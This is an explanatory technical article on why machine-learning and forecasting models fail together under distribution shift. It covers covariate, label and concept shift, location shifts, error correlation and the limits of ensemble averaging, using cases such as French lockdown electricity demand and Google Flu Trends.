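# Why machine-learning models fail together when conditions change

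## Regimes, stationarity and the kinds of shift

A machine-learning model is a prediction rule that a computer fits to past examples. The rule is useful only if new cases resemble those examples. When conditions change, new cases stop resembling the old ones, and models that different people built separately can go wrong at the same time and in the same direction.

The French lockdown of 2020 shows how a sudden change in conditions can make a forecasting model less accurate. Électricité de France, the country's main electricity provider, forecasts national demand chiefly with a generalized additive model, which adds up separate smooth effects of temperature, season, day of the week and recent demand. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, fitted such a model to half-hourly demand from January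 2012 to August 2019 and tested it on the months that followed. Its average error was 1.39% up to mid-March 2020, when the lockdown began. The error rose to 4.83% over the next month and was 3.12% from mid-April to early June. During the lockdown, demand on every day of the week came to resemble Saturday demand, but the model still forecast ordinary working days.

Obst and colleagues also ran several variants, some of which updated with each new observation. These too tended to forecast too much demand at the start of the lockdown. Most of the variants extended the same additive model, so their agreement is less surprising than it would be among unrelated designs. Still, the case raises two questions about any group of models in use when conditions change. Why do their errors coincide, and how fast does their performance fall and recover?

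### Training data, test data and one distribution

Each example in a dataset pairs inputs x (here temperature, the calendar and recent demand) with an outcome y (demand in a given half-hour). A joint distribution, P(x, y), gives the probability of every combination of the two. Developers fit the model to one part of the data, the training data, and hold back another part as test data. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard procedure, in which both parts come from the same distribution but have no examples in common. The average error on the test data is then used to estimate the error on new cases. The estimate is good as long as the new cases also come from that distribution, but the procedure does not check whether they do.

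### Regimes, breaks and drift

A regime is a period when the process generating the data keeps roughly the same statistical properties. *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (2026), for instance, divides French daily demand from January 2019 to January 2021 into 441 days before the first lockdown, 56 days of lockdown and 249 days after it.

Stationarity is the assumption that those properties do not change over time. Imperial College London's *Strict Stationarity* distinguishes two strengths of it. Under strict stationarity, the joint distribution of any set of observations is the same whatever the date. Hardly any real series meets that standard, so statisticians usually settle for second-order stationarity: a constant mean, a constant variance, and an autocovariance (the degree to which values a fixed interval apart move together) that does not depend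 on the date. Raw electricity demand fails even this, because people use more power in winter. A demand forecaster needs somewhat less, only that the relation of demand to weather and calendar stays the same, so that the residuals, the differences between actual and forecast demand, stay centred on the same value.

A structural break is an abrupt, lasting change in the process that generates the data, and residuals are useful for detecting one. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) describes removing the effects of temperature and season from French demand, then looking for dates at which the mean of the residuals jumps. In one period found this way, from October 2022 to March 2023 during the energy crisis, demand averaged 10.6% below the level expected for the weather and season.

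How long a change must last to count as persistent depends on how far ahead the model forecasts. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) calls the 2020 lockdown a "non-persistent structural break" because demand stayed low only for a while. A 56-day change is a regime of its own for a model that forecasts one day ahead, but closer to an interruption for one that forecasts many months ahead.

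Drift is change spread over time. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines the width of a change as the distance between its start and end points. An abrupt change has width zero. In gradual drift, the width is positive and the old and new processes coexist for a time, with more and more observations coming from the new one. In incremental drift, a single process changes continuously, as when a traffic camera's lens slowly wears and its pictures get worse. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) adds recurrent drift, in which an earlier state returns.

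### Covariate, label and concept shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was fitted to and the data people use it on. To see where the difference lies, one can split the joint distribution into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) describes how often each kind of input turns up. P(y | x) describes how the outcome depends on the input.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then applied to cartoons. A cartoon cat still has the label "cat", but the training data contained no cartoons.

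In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. The same chapter gives the example of names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States, so a translation system fitted to one region's usage would choose the wrong word in another. Google Flu Trends, which estimated how common flu was from web searches, is a case that unfolded over time. According to lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, it failed because of a change in the relation between how many people searched for certain words and how many had the flu.

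In label shift, the frequency of the outcomes, P(y), changes while P(x | y) stays the same. This is easier to see when the joint distribution is written as P(x, y) = P(y) · P(x | y). For example, a disease may become more common but produce the same symptoms as before. Suppose 80% of people with flu have a cough, compared with 10% of people without it. If 5% of patients have flu, a coughing patient has about a 30% chance of having it. If an epidemic raises the share of patients with flu to 30%, that chance rises to about 77%. Label shift therefore also changes P(y | x), so a diagnostic model that was well tuned before the epidemic will miss cases.

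Some authors call any change in the joint distribution "concept drift", and others reserve the phrase for a change in P(y | x). Concept shift, as defined above, is only a change in P(y | x). The distinction matters because developers can detect a covariate shift from the inputs alone, but they typically need outcomes as well to detect a concept shift. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped overnight. The pictures would stay the same, so inspecting them could not reveal the change.

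Real breaks usually involve more than one type of shift. During the French lockdown, the previous day's demand, which was an input to the model, fell. This was a covariate shift. There was also a concept shift, because people used less power on a Monday at a given temperature than they had before. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) explains that if a variable missing from the data influences both the inputs and the outcome, a change in it can produce covariate, label and concept shift at once. In France the missing variable was plausibly something like the number of people going out to work.

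Some evidence suggests that changes in the relation between inputs and outcome, P(y | x), usually account for more of the lost accuracy than changes in the inputs do. Liu, Wang and colleagues (*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, 2023) fitted models to records from one place, mostly a US state or a city, and tested them on another. They took 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points and divided each loss between changed inputs and a changed relation. The changed relation accounted for more than half of the loss in 87.2% of the pairs. A later version of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), covers eight datasets and again finds that changes in P(y | x) are the most prevalent.

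But these are mainly differences between places, and concept shift may not dominate every break. In the one comparison across time that Liu and colleagues highlight, accuracy on a census task about public health coverage fell by 6.4 points between 2010 and 2017, and concept shift explained only 13% of the loss. They also expect strong concept shift to be rarer in images and text, where the input usually contains most of the information needed to determine the outcome.

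Sometimes covariate shift and concept shift cannot be separated. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual definition of concept shift fails when new inputs lie outside the range of the old ones. We can't tell whether the relation between input and outcome has changed at an input that never occurred in the old data, because we don't know what the relation was there before. Chen and Xia instead match new inputs with old ones, mostly close neighbours, and compare outcomes across the matched pairs.

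### Why a held-out test misses dependence on the period

Suppose a feature predicts the outcome well in one regime but not in the next. A model that relies on it will score well if the training and test data both come from the first regime. The held-out score estimates the expected error under P_old(x, y), but the error that matters after a break is the one under P_new(x, y). Two models can have the same score under P_old and very different errors under P_new. More test data from the old regime make the score more precise but do not reduce the gap between a model's error under P_old and its error under P_new. Cross-validation has the same limitation because it repeatedly splits a single dataset.

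Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, measured how much accuracy fell on later data, using 37,921 portraits from American high-school yearbooks taken between 1905 and 2013. They trained models to classify portraits by sex, using all portraits up to a given date except for 30% held back from each period. They then tested the models on the held-back portraits and on portraits from later years. The best convolutional networks (image models that build up features from small patches) scored about 93% on held-back portraits from the latest training period, but averaged about 79% on later years. Hairstyles, clothing and image quality had changed, which the held-back portraits could not show because they came from the same years as the training data.

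The gap is not always so large, or even present. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) compares testing models that predict clicks on advertisements on a random sample of the whole record with testing them on the nearest future days. The score is the probability that a model ranks a clicked advertisement above an unclicked one. From one starting date, three models scored 0.0135 to 0.0141 higher on the random sample. From another, the difference was below 0.001 in either direction.

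Testing on later dates is an improvement because it can expose drift that is already under way, but not a break that has yet to happen. The 1.39% error in the French case came from such a test, on six and a half months that followed the training period, when the old regime still held.

### Two measures of shared failure

For numerical forecasts the measure is error correlation: how closely two models' errors move together across cases, from −1 to 1. Write e₁ and e₂ for the two models' errors, forecast minus actual, on each case. Then

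error correlation = covariance(e₁, e₂) / (standard deviation of e₁ × standard deviation of e₂)

When the correlation between two models' errors is 1, the errors rise and fall together. At 0 they have no linear relation, and at −1 one model's error is above its own average whenever the other's is below its own.

The correlation between two models' errors depends on the period chosen, because the calculation subtracts each model's average error over that period. Suppose two demand forecasters have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1 gigawatt, and after a break both forecast 5 gigawatts too high on average. The correlation is zero within the old regime and within the new one. Over a record that is half old and half new, it is 0.86, because the common jump adds 6.25 to the covariance and to each variance (6.25 / 7.25). A correlation computed only after the break would not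 show that both models were wrong by the same 5 gigawatts, so it has to be read alongside the average errors.

For classifiers, whose answers are simply right or wrong, the obvious measure is how often two models are right or wrong together. Accurate models score high on this by chance alone. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore corrected for chance with a statistic from the social sciences, Cohen's kappa. They call the result error consistency; a more literal name is chance-adjusted error overlap. If the models have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the expected overlap is

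expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and the adjusted measure is

(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Zero means no more overlap than chance would give, and 1 means that the models fail on exactly the same cases.

If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81% of cases and both wrong on 1%, a total of 82%. If they are instead right or wrong together on 94% of cases, the adjusted overlap is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67. They are then both wrong on the same 7% of cases, seven times the rate expected under independence. The second model is therefore much less useful as a check on the first, even though each is still 90% accurate.

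Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, supply a plain reading of the figure. When two models are equally accurate, it equals the share of cases on which one would have to copy the other's result, answering independently on the rest, to produce the observed overlap. Here that is two-thirds. They also show where the measure misleads:

- Unequal accuracy caps it. A model that is 95% accurate and one that is 70% accurate cannot score above about 0.22, even if every error of the better model is also an error of the weaker one.
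- It is undefined when neither model makes any errors, and it is zero when exactly one of them is perfect.
- It is noisy. With 400 test cases the 95% confidence interval can still be about 0.2 wide.

Correcting for chance matters especially after a shift, because accuracy falls. If two independent models drop from 90% to 60% accuracy, their expected overlap drops from 82% to 52%. Judged by raw overlap, they would seem more diverse, though they are exactly as independent as before. The measure also counts two models as agreeing when both are wrong but give different wrong answers. A high score does not prove that the models have anything in common, because two unrelated methods can reach 0.67 if some cases are simply hard for both.

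## Why a model fitted to the old regime fails in the new one

Every forecasting model is wrong in some respects, but most of the time this does little harm. In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, the econometricians Clements and Hendry (2010) work out which faults cause forecast failure, when forecasts turn out much less accurate than the model's past fit would suggest. They trace forecast errors to seven sources and ask whether each one moves the average error away from zero. A source that shifts the average makes the forecasts miss repeatedly in the same direction, while the others only make the errors more scattered.

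| Source of error | Effect on the average error |
|---|---|
| The long-run mean or trend moves after the forecast date (a location shift) | Moves it away from zero |
| Other coefficients change, such as the weight on last period's value | Often none |
| The model has a past mean or trend wrong, for instance because it ignores an earlier shift | Moves it away from zero |
| The model has the past dynamics wrong, for instance because it uses too few past values | Often none |
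| The data are inaccurate, especially the latest figures | Can move it away from zero |
| The estimated coefficients differ from the true ones | Usually little; mainly adds scatter |
| Unpredictable noise | Usually none; adds scatter |

A model is misspecified if its form differs from that of the process generating the data. Misspecification alone rarely causes forecast failure. Suppose an outcome depends on two inputs,

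y = a + b₁(z₁ − k₁) + b₂(z₂ − k₂) + noise

where k₁ and k₂ are the inputs' means, and a forecaster leaves out z₂. The forecasts are less accurate than they could be, but they are right on average, because z₂ − k₂ averages zero. The omission also enlarged the errors on past data by the same amount, so the forecaster already knows how accurate the model is. If the mean of z₂ later rises by d, the forecasts will miss by b₂d on average. That failure takes both an omission and a shift. A shift in a is worse, because even a model with both inputs and the right coefficients then misses by the full change.

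Clements and Hendry point out that there would be no break for a model that included a variable switching on at the date of the break. But to include that variable, a forecaster would have to know the date and size of the break in advance.

Location shifts also tend to be larger than other changes. Hendry (2004) notes in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-Correction Models* that an economy growing at 2.5% a year grows by about 0.6% a quarter, so even doubling its growth rate would change a one-quarter forecast by only about 0.6%. The long-run level of a ratio such as money to spending has no such natural limit.

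### A mean that moves

Consider a series that returns to its mean after each disturbance:

y(t) = m + r(y(t−1) − m) + noise

Here m is the long-run mean, and r, between 0 and 1, is the share of any gap from the mean that carries over to the next period. Suppose a model has exactly the right form and the right values of m and r, so it forecasts m + r(y(t−1) − m). Then the mean moves to m*, and the outcome becomes m* + r(y(t−1) − m*) + noise. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome gives

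average shortfall = (1 − r)(m* − m)

The latest observation, y(t−1), cancels out, so the average shortfall is the same in every later period, however far the series has already moved, until someone changes the model.

For example, let m = 2, m* = 6 and r = 0.5. Without the noise, the series and its one-step forecasts run as follows:

| Period after the break | Latest value | Forecast | Outcome | Shortfall |
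|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Much later | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

In the second period the model forecasts a fall from 4 to 3, but the series rises to 5. Hendry finds that forecasts tend to move in the opposite direction to the data after a shift in the mean.

The average shortfall grows as forecasts look further ahead. At h steps it is (1 − rʰ)(m* − m), which is 3 at two steps, 3.5 at three, and close to 4 at long horizons. A higher r reduces the error at short horizons because the forecast stays closer to the latest value. With r = 0.9 the one-step shortfall is only 0.4, but it still approaches 4 as the horizon grows. Hendry gives rough magnitudes for the narrow money stock in the United Kingdom, where about a tenth of any gap closes each period. A shift of 0.5 in the long-run mean produces a one-step error of 5%, more than three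 times the usual noise of 1.5%. At long horizons the error reaches 50% of the money stock.

If r changes to r* while the mean stays at m, the error becomes (r* − r)(y(t−1) − m) plus noise. The gap y(t−1) − m averages zero, so the error does too. If r goes from 0.5 to 0.8 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the typical (root-mean-square) one-step error rises from 1 to about 1.12. The shift in the mean from 2 to 6 raises it from 1 to about 2.24.

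This holds only if the mean stays constant, and often it will not. One can also write the series as y(t) = c + r·y(t−1) + noise, which has a mean of c/(1 − r). If c = 1 and r = 0.5, the mean is 2. If r then rises to 0.8 and c does not change, the mean rises to 5, so the change in r has caused a location shift.

### Hedgehog plots

A trend that slows down has a similar effect. If a model uses the old growth rate, its forecast h years ahead is too high by roughly h times the difference between the old rate and the new one. Each new forecast starts from the latest figure but has the same error.

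Jennifer Castle and David Hendry give an example in *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*, published by Economics Observatory. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the United Kingdom's official fiscal forecaster, makes five-year forecasts of output per hour worked. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, it kept forecasting a return to the pre-2008 growth rate. That return did not come, and each forecast rose further and further above actual productivity. The forecasts had a root-mean-square error of 3.63, on an index where the first quarter of 2009 is 100. Re-estimating the trend from very recent data would have cut the error to 1.21.

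The forecasters had some excuse, because the change of trend around 2011, obvious now, was unclear at the time, and the early productivity figures were unreliable. Statisticians fill gaps in those figures with rules based on past behaviour, which can go wrong after a shift just as forecasts can. Castle and Hendry still treat the repeated errors differently from the first, because forecasters can't be blamed for missing an unforeseeable shock but can avoid making the same error for years afterwards.

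### Features that predicted the outcome only in the old regime

Few machine-learning models contain an explicit long-run mean, but the same reasoning extends to them. Write f_old(x) and f_new(x) for the average outcome at input x before and after the break, and f̂(x) for the model's prediction. Then

f̂(x) − f_new(x) = [f̂(x) − f_old(x)] + [f_old(x) − f_new(x)]

The first bracket is misfit, or how far the model is from the old relation, and the second is concept shift. In the series whose mean moved, the first bracket was zero and the second was the same at every x. In most machine-learning problems the second bracket varies with x, and it can be large if the model relies on a feature that has stopped predicting the outcome.

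Google Flu Trends relied on such features. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study from Google and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes how Google built the first model. Google selected about 40 of 50 million common search queries whose volume had tracked the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness. The five years of data contained only seasonal flu. Google held out one season as a test, and the estimates tracked it about as well as the seasons used for fitting. Then a new flu virus caused a pandemic in 2009. The correlation between the estimates and the official figures fell from 0.906 before the pandemic to 0.29 in its first wave.

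Searches about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia made up almost half of the search volume in the model. They had tracked seasonal flu closely, but during the pandemic people made far fewer of them than expected from the number of flu cases. Searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to track the official figures. Cook and colleagues are unsure why behaviour changed. The pandemic began in spring, when people may search differently, and people with mild illness may have been more willing to see a doctor, which would have changed the official figures too.

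In the second wave the correlation recovered to 0.916, but the root-mean-square error was 0.023, almost four times its value before the pandemic. The model's estimates followed the timing of the wave but were too low. An updated model did much better, with correlations of 0.945 in the first wave and 0.985 in the second, though the first-wave figure is not a fair test because Google had fitted the updated model to data from that wave.

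*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines this kind of feature by dividing a model's input into a core part and a spurious part. Adding the spurious part to the core part improves predictions on the training data but not in deployment.

Ordinary fitting does not exclude inputs whose relation to the outcome will change, and it often favors them. *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions* (2017) gives an example with two inputs, one that keeps its relation to the outcome when conditions change and another that predicts better in the old data but loses that relation. Any method that chooses inputs by their performance on the old data will select the second. Its predictions under the new conditions can then be arbitrarily bad, even with unlimited old data.

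The order in which neural networks learn features makes this worse. Training adjusts a network in proportion to its remaining errors. According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), once a classifier fits most examples confidently with a spurious feature, those examples cause little further adjustment, so training does less to teach it the core features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a version of this for a small two-layer network. The true rule there is "one or the other but not both", and the data also contain a simpler, misleading pattern. The simpler pattern eventually suppresses the true rule, and it always dominates when its correlation with the outcome is as strong as possible. The proof covers only this network and rule, so it does not show how often this happens in larger systems.

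Held-out scores do not expose the problem, as the yearbook portraits showed. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) deliberately produced sets of models that scored about equally on familiar data but behaved differently on unfamiliar data.

A model can fail even when only the record-keeping changes. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, predicted deaths in the intensive care unit of a Boston hospital from each patient's first 24 hours of data. In 2008 the hospital changed its record system, and every measurement got a new code. Heart rate went from item 211 to item 220045. The change left those inputs empty for a model fitted to the old codes. The worst-hit model's probability of ranking a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived fell by 0.29. Using clinicians' knowledge to group 181 codes into 68 medical categories,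 so that both heart-rate codes counted as heart rate, limited the drop to 0.06. Automatic ways of compressing or grouping the codes did not fully solve the problem.

There is poor evidence that restricting a model to inputs that cause the outcome helps it when conditions change. Reddy and colleagues cite a comparison by Nastl and Hardt on 16 tabular datasets, in which models that used every available input beat those restricted to causal inputs on both old and new data. They attribute this to missing variables. An input that does not cause the outcome can stand in for an unrecorded variable that does. If that variable shifts, a model without the stand-in has no information about the change.

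### Misfit where training data were scarce

A model's average error can rise after a regime change even if the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. A model fits best where it had many training examples. If inputs that were rare in the old regime become common in the new one, errors that hardly affected the old average error become common too.

How serious this is depends on whether the model has the right form. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* that if a model can represent the true relation, an ordinary fit to the old data is as good as any method can be, up to a constant factor. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of old examples, but it is larger if predictions for the new inputs depend on coefficients that were hard to estimate from the old data.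 For a line through the origin, y = bx + noise, the error from estimating b is proportional to the average of x² among the new inputs divided by its average among the old ones. If new inputs are typically three times as large, the error is nine times as large, and offsetting it would take nine times as much old data.

More data does not help in the same way if the model has the wrong form. Suppose the true relation is y = x² and the old inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best-fitting straight line is y = x − 1/6, which is never off by more than 0.17 in that range. At x = 2 it predicts 1.83, but the true value is 4. More examples between 0 and 1 would still give the same line. This is consistent with the finding that misspecification alone is fairly harmless, because that finding assumes the inputs keep their old distribution.

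One correction is to weight each old example by how much more common its inputs are in the new regime than in the old one. Ge and colleagues prove that this is the best approach in certain cases where the model's form is wrong. But it requires old examples near the new inputs, and in the example above there are none near x = 2.

### When more old data make predictions worse

Under concept shift, training on more data from the old regime can make predictions worse in the new one. *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, by Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, shows this in a model simple enough to solve exactly. It uses ridge regression, which chooses coefficients to minimise the squared error plus a penalty on large coefficients. In the old regime, the outcome is β·x plus noise, where β is a list of coefficients, one per input. In the new regime, the coefficients are β̃ and the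 inputs have the same distribution. Two numbers describe the change: κ, the length of β̃ divided by the length of β, and θ, the angle between them.

With no data at all, the penalty keeps every coefficient at zero, so the model predicts zero for every case. With unlimited old data, it learns β exactly. If all the inputs have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, its squared errors in the new regime, leaving out noise and dividing by the squared length of β, are

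no data: κ²

unlimited old data: 1 − 2κ cos θ + κ²

The second is smaller only if κ cos θ is above 1/2. If every effect shrinks to 80% of its old size, old data reduce the error from 0.64 to 0.04. If every effect shrinks to 40%, old data raise the error from 0.16 to 0.36, because the model learns effects that are now much too strong. If the effects keep their overall size but change direction, old data increase the error once the angle exceeds 60 degrees. The threshold does not depend on the amount of noise.

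The exact result holds only when the numbers of examples and inputs are both very large and in a fixed ratio, the penalty is the best one for the old regime, and the change is a single jump. Under these conditions, the error moves steadily in one direction as old data accumulate. If some inputs vary much more than others, the error can change direction. The model learns the high-variance inputs first, so a strong shift that affects only the low-variance ones can make the error fall at first and then rise.

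Nguyen and colleagues found similar behaviour outside the exact model. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to infer a linear relation from examples in its input. When the relation changed enough, longer lists of examples made its predictions worse. They also trained classifiers on images of handwritten digits and clothing, then scrambled some components of the test images so that these no longer indicated the right answer. When few informative components remained, classifiers trained on more images were less accurate. The researchers built these shifts themselves, so the experiments confirm the mechanism but do not show how often real breaks are strong enough to trigger it.

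The ridge model's errors average zero because its inputs average zero. In Clements and Hendry's terms, this is a change in coefficients rather than a location shift, but it can still be severe. In the earlier series with r = 0.5, the previous value explained only a quarter of the variance, so the model had little accuracy to lose when r changed. A model that gets most of its accuracy from its inputs can lose more.

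### What better fitting could have prevented

Developers need to know which kind of failure they have before they can choose a remedy. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) divide a loss of accuracy into three parts, according to its cause: more cases that are familiar but difficult, a changed relation between inputs and outcomes for inputs found in both the training data and the new data, and inputs that were rare or absent in training. They tested this method on models that used census data to predict whether a person has a job, with shifts whose cause they knew.

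- One training set had too many people aged 25 or under. Reweighting the same records raised accuracy in the general population from 69% to 80%.
- Another had nobody over 25, so reweighting could not help. Adding records from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.
- A model fitted in West Virginia without data on education was 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Adding education to the West Virginia records raised this to 70%.

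In the first and third cases, data from the old population was enough, given the right weights or the right variable. Similarly, when the hospital changed its codes, a better grouping of existing measurements removed most of the damage. But someone had to know what was different about the new setting, and they would not have learned that from a better score on the old data.

No fit to past data can prevent the first errors after an unforeseen location shift. The series with a mean of 2 could keep that mean or move to a mean of 6. Its past is the same in either case, so any method fitted to that past gives the same long-range forecast. A forecast of 2 misses by 4 if the mean moves. A forecast of 4 misses by 2 either way, and any other forecast misses by more than 2 in one of the two cases. A longer record might show how often the mean has moved before, but not when it will move next.

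Information from outside the historical data can sometimes correct a model's forecasts. When British output collapsed in 2020, an econometric model predicted a large jump in unemployment, because past falls in output had led to heavy job losses. This time they did not, because the government's furlough scheme paid to keep people in their jobs. Castle and Hendry report that the forecasts became accurate again once the model included an estimate of the scheme's effect.

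## How one change puts the same error into many models

The gap between the old relation and the new one, f_old(x) − f_new(x), does not depend on the model, so every model fitted to the old regime has this term in its error.

### Shared error and own error

Suppose several developers fit models to data from the same regime, with the same inputs. After a break the outcome is f_new(x) plus noise, so the error of model i (forecast minus actual) is

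eᵢ = [f_old(x) − f_new(x)] + c(x) − noise + uᵢ(x)

Here c(x), the misfit that the models share, is the average gap between prediction and the old relation across all the models that developers might have built from such data. The last term, uᵢ(x), is model i's own error, which is how far it departs from that average because of its method, its sample of the data or the random numbers used in its training. The first three terms are the same for every model and add up to the shared error.

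Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Learning under random distributional shifts*, prove a related result for three ways of predicting how newly arrived refugees will fare in the long run. One method uses old records of long-run outcomes, another uses newer records of short-run outcomes, and the third uses both. The change since the latest records adds the same amount to each method's mean squared error, because none of them has data on it, while earlier changes affect the three methods differently. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that the direction of a change can't be predicted from earlier changes.

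To get the error correlation, assume that own errors average zero, have the same variance in every model, and are unrelated both to each other and to the shared error. The covariance of two models' errors is then just the variance of the shared error, because everything else averages out. Each model's variance is the shared variance plus its own. So

error correlation = shared variance / (shared variance + own variance)

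The shared error includes noise in the outcome. Even two perfect models would have an error correlation of 1, because that noise would be their only error.

Larger datasets can also raise the correlation between models' errors. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) splits the difference between estimates from two populations into the sampling error in each and the shift between them. More data reduce only the sampling error. If developers draw separate samples, this error differs from model to model, so the models' errors become more alike as the samples grow.

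### The limit to averaging

When N models are averaged, the shared error passes straight through and the own errors partly cancel:

mean squared error of the average = shared + own/N

"Shared" and "own" are now mean squares. The next example assumes that the error averages zero, so these mean squares equal variances. In the old regime, the shared part is 0.25 and the own part is 1. A break then adds 4 to the shared part.

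| | Shared | Own | Error correlation | Error of one model | Error of ten averaged | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old regime | 0.25 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.35 | 72% |
| After the break | 4.25 | 1 | 0.81 | 5.25 | 4.35 | 17% |

Averaging reduces the error by 0.9 in both rows. For squared error, this reduction always equals the average squared distance between the models' predictions and their mean. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) derives this relation for a wider class of error measures. In the example, the predictions are spread as widely after the break as before it, so averaging still removes the same amount, but that amount is now small compared with the total error.

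Another way to put the limit is to ask how many independent models would do as well as the N correlated ones. If ρ is the error correlation, the answer is

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten models are worth about 3.6 independent ones before the break and 1.2 after it. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/ρ independent models, which is 5 before the break and 1.24 after. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derived bounds of this kind for any set of dependent estimates, long before anyone applied them to machine learning.

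In the example, the break moves the outcome up on some cases and down on others. If it instead made every forecast too low by exactly 2, the mean squared error would still rise by 4, and averaging ten models would still remove only 17% of it. But the correlation between the models' errors, computed on post-break data, would stay at 0.20, as it stayed at zero for the two demand forecasters that were both 5 gigawatts too high. Location shifts often produce this kind of common bias.

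A formula by Ueda and Nakano, which *DICE* (2021) sets out, keeps the two effects apart:

mean squared error of the average = bias² + variance/N + (1 − 1/N) × covariance

Here bias and variance are averaged over the models, and covariance is averaged over pairs of models. With the constant shift of 2, the sum is 4 + 0.125 + 0.225 = 4.35, as in the table, and almost all of it comes from bias.

Biases cancel only if some models guess too high and others too low. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested this by having 15 language models estimate 529 quantities that can only be guessed at roughly. Each model guessed too high on average. The bias of their combined estimate was therefore as large as the average bias of a single model, whereas independent biases would have made it 3.87 times smaller. The errors of single answers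 from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so thirty such answers would be worth 1.65 independent ones. Shared error was already most of the problem on these ordinary questions, without any change in conditions.

### Why unlike methods miss on the same side

All models share concept shift by definition. It is less obvious why models of quite different kinds should also share misfit, as c(x) implies. The earlier example of y = x², with old inputs between 0 and 1, shows how this happens. Suppose a new input is x = 2.5, where the true value is 6.25.

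- The best straight line through the old data, y = x − 1/6, predicts 2.33.
- A regression tree divides the inputs into ranges and predicts one number in each. Beyond the training data, as *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) explains, it keeps returning the value it learned at the edge, here about 1.
- A nearest-neighbour method copies the outcome of the most similar old example, which is also about 1.
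- A neural network may do worse still. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) finds that as inputs move away from the training data, a network's predictions often approach a constant, roughly the best guess it could make without seeing the input. In this example that constant is the average old outcome, 1/3.

All four predictions are much too low. Their average is 1.17, and averaging reduces the mean squared error by only 2%. The straight line alone would have done better.

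Models all err in the same direction whenever the true value lies outside the range of their predictions. Models fitted to the same data usually differ little on familiar inputs, so a change in conditions only has to shift the outcome by more than that small difference to make them all too high or all too low. For example, if three models forecast electricity demand of 60, 61 and 62 gigawatts and demand is 61.5, two forecasts are too low and one is too high. If a lockdown cuts demand to 55, all three are too high.

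The direction of the error also depends on how the true values behave outside the old range. If the true value at x = 2.5 had been 1.5, the line would have been too high and the tree too low. A developer who had included x² as an input would have got 6.25 exactly. Old data cannot show which continuation is right. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) illustrates this with the sine function and a polynomial that follows it closely between −π and π. At 2π the sine is 0, but the polynomial is about 12. Which continuation a model follows depends on the developer's choice of inputs and model type, so some of the shared error comes from developers making similar choices.

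### Inputs that are hard for every classifier

A classifier's error cannot be divided into amounts in the same way, but a model of software failure shows how classifiers can come to share errors. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Engineers hoped that independently written programs would fail independently. In the NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out when that would be true.

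For each input, let q be the share of all programs that developers might have written that fail on it. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability q². Inputs vary, so the overall probability is the average of q²:

probability that both fail = (mean of q)² + variance of q

If programs failed independently, there would be only the first term. The second term is zero only if every input is equally likely to make a program fail, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications. Programs written by teams that never met will therefore tend to fail together if some inputs are harder than others. The same holds for classifiers, where q is the share of possible classifiers that get an input wrong.

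Even slight variation in difficulty among inputs can make voting much less effective. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical populations, a program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, a vote among five would cut the failure rate more than 100,000-fold. With the variation in difficulty, it cuts the rate about 100-fold, and getting the rate below one in a billion takes seventeen programs instead of five.

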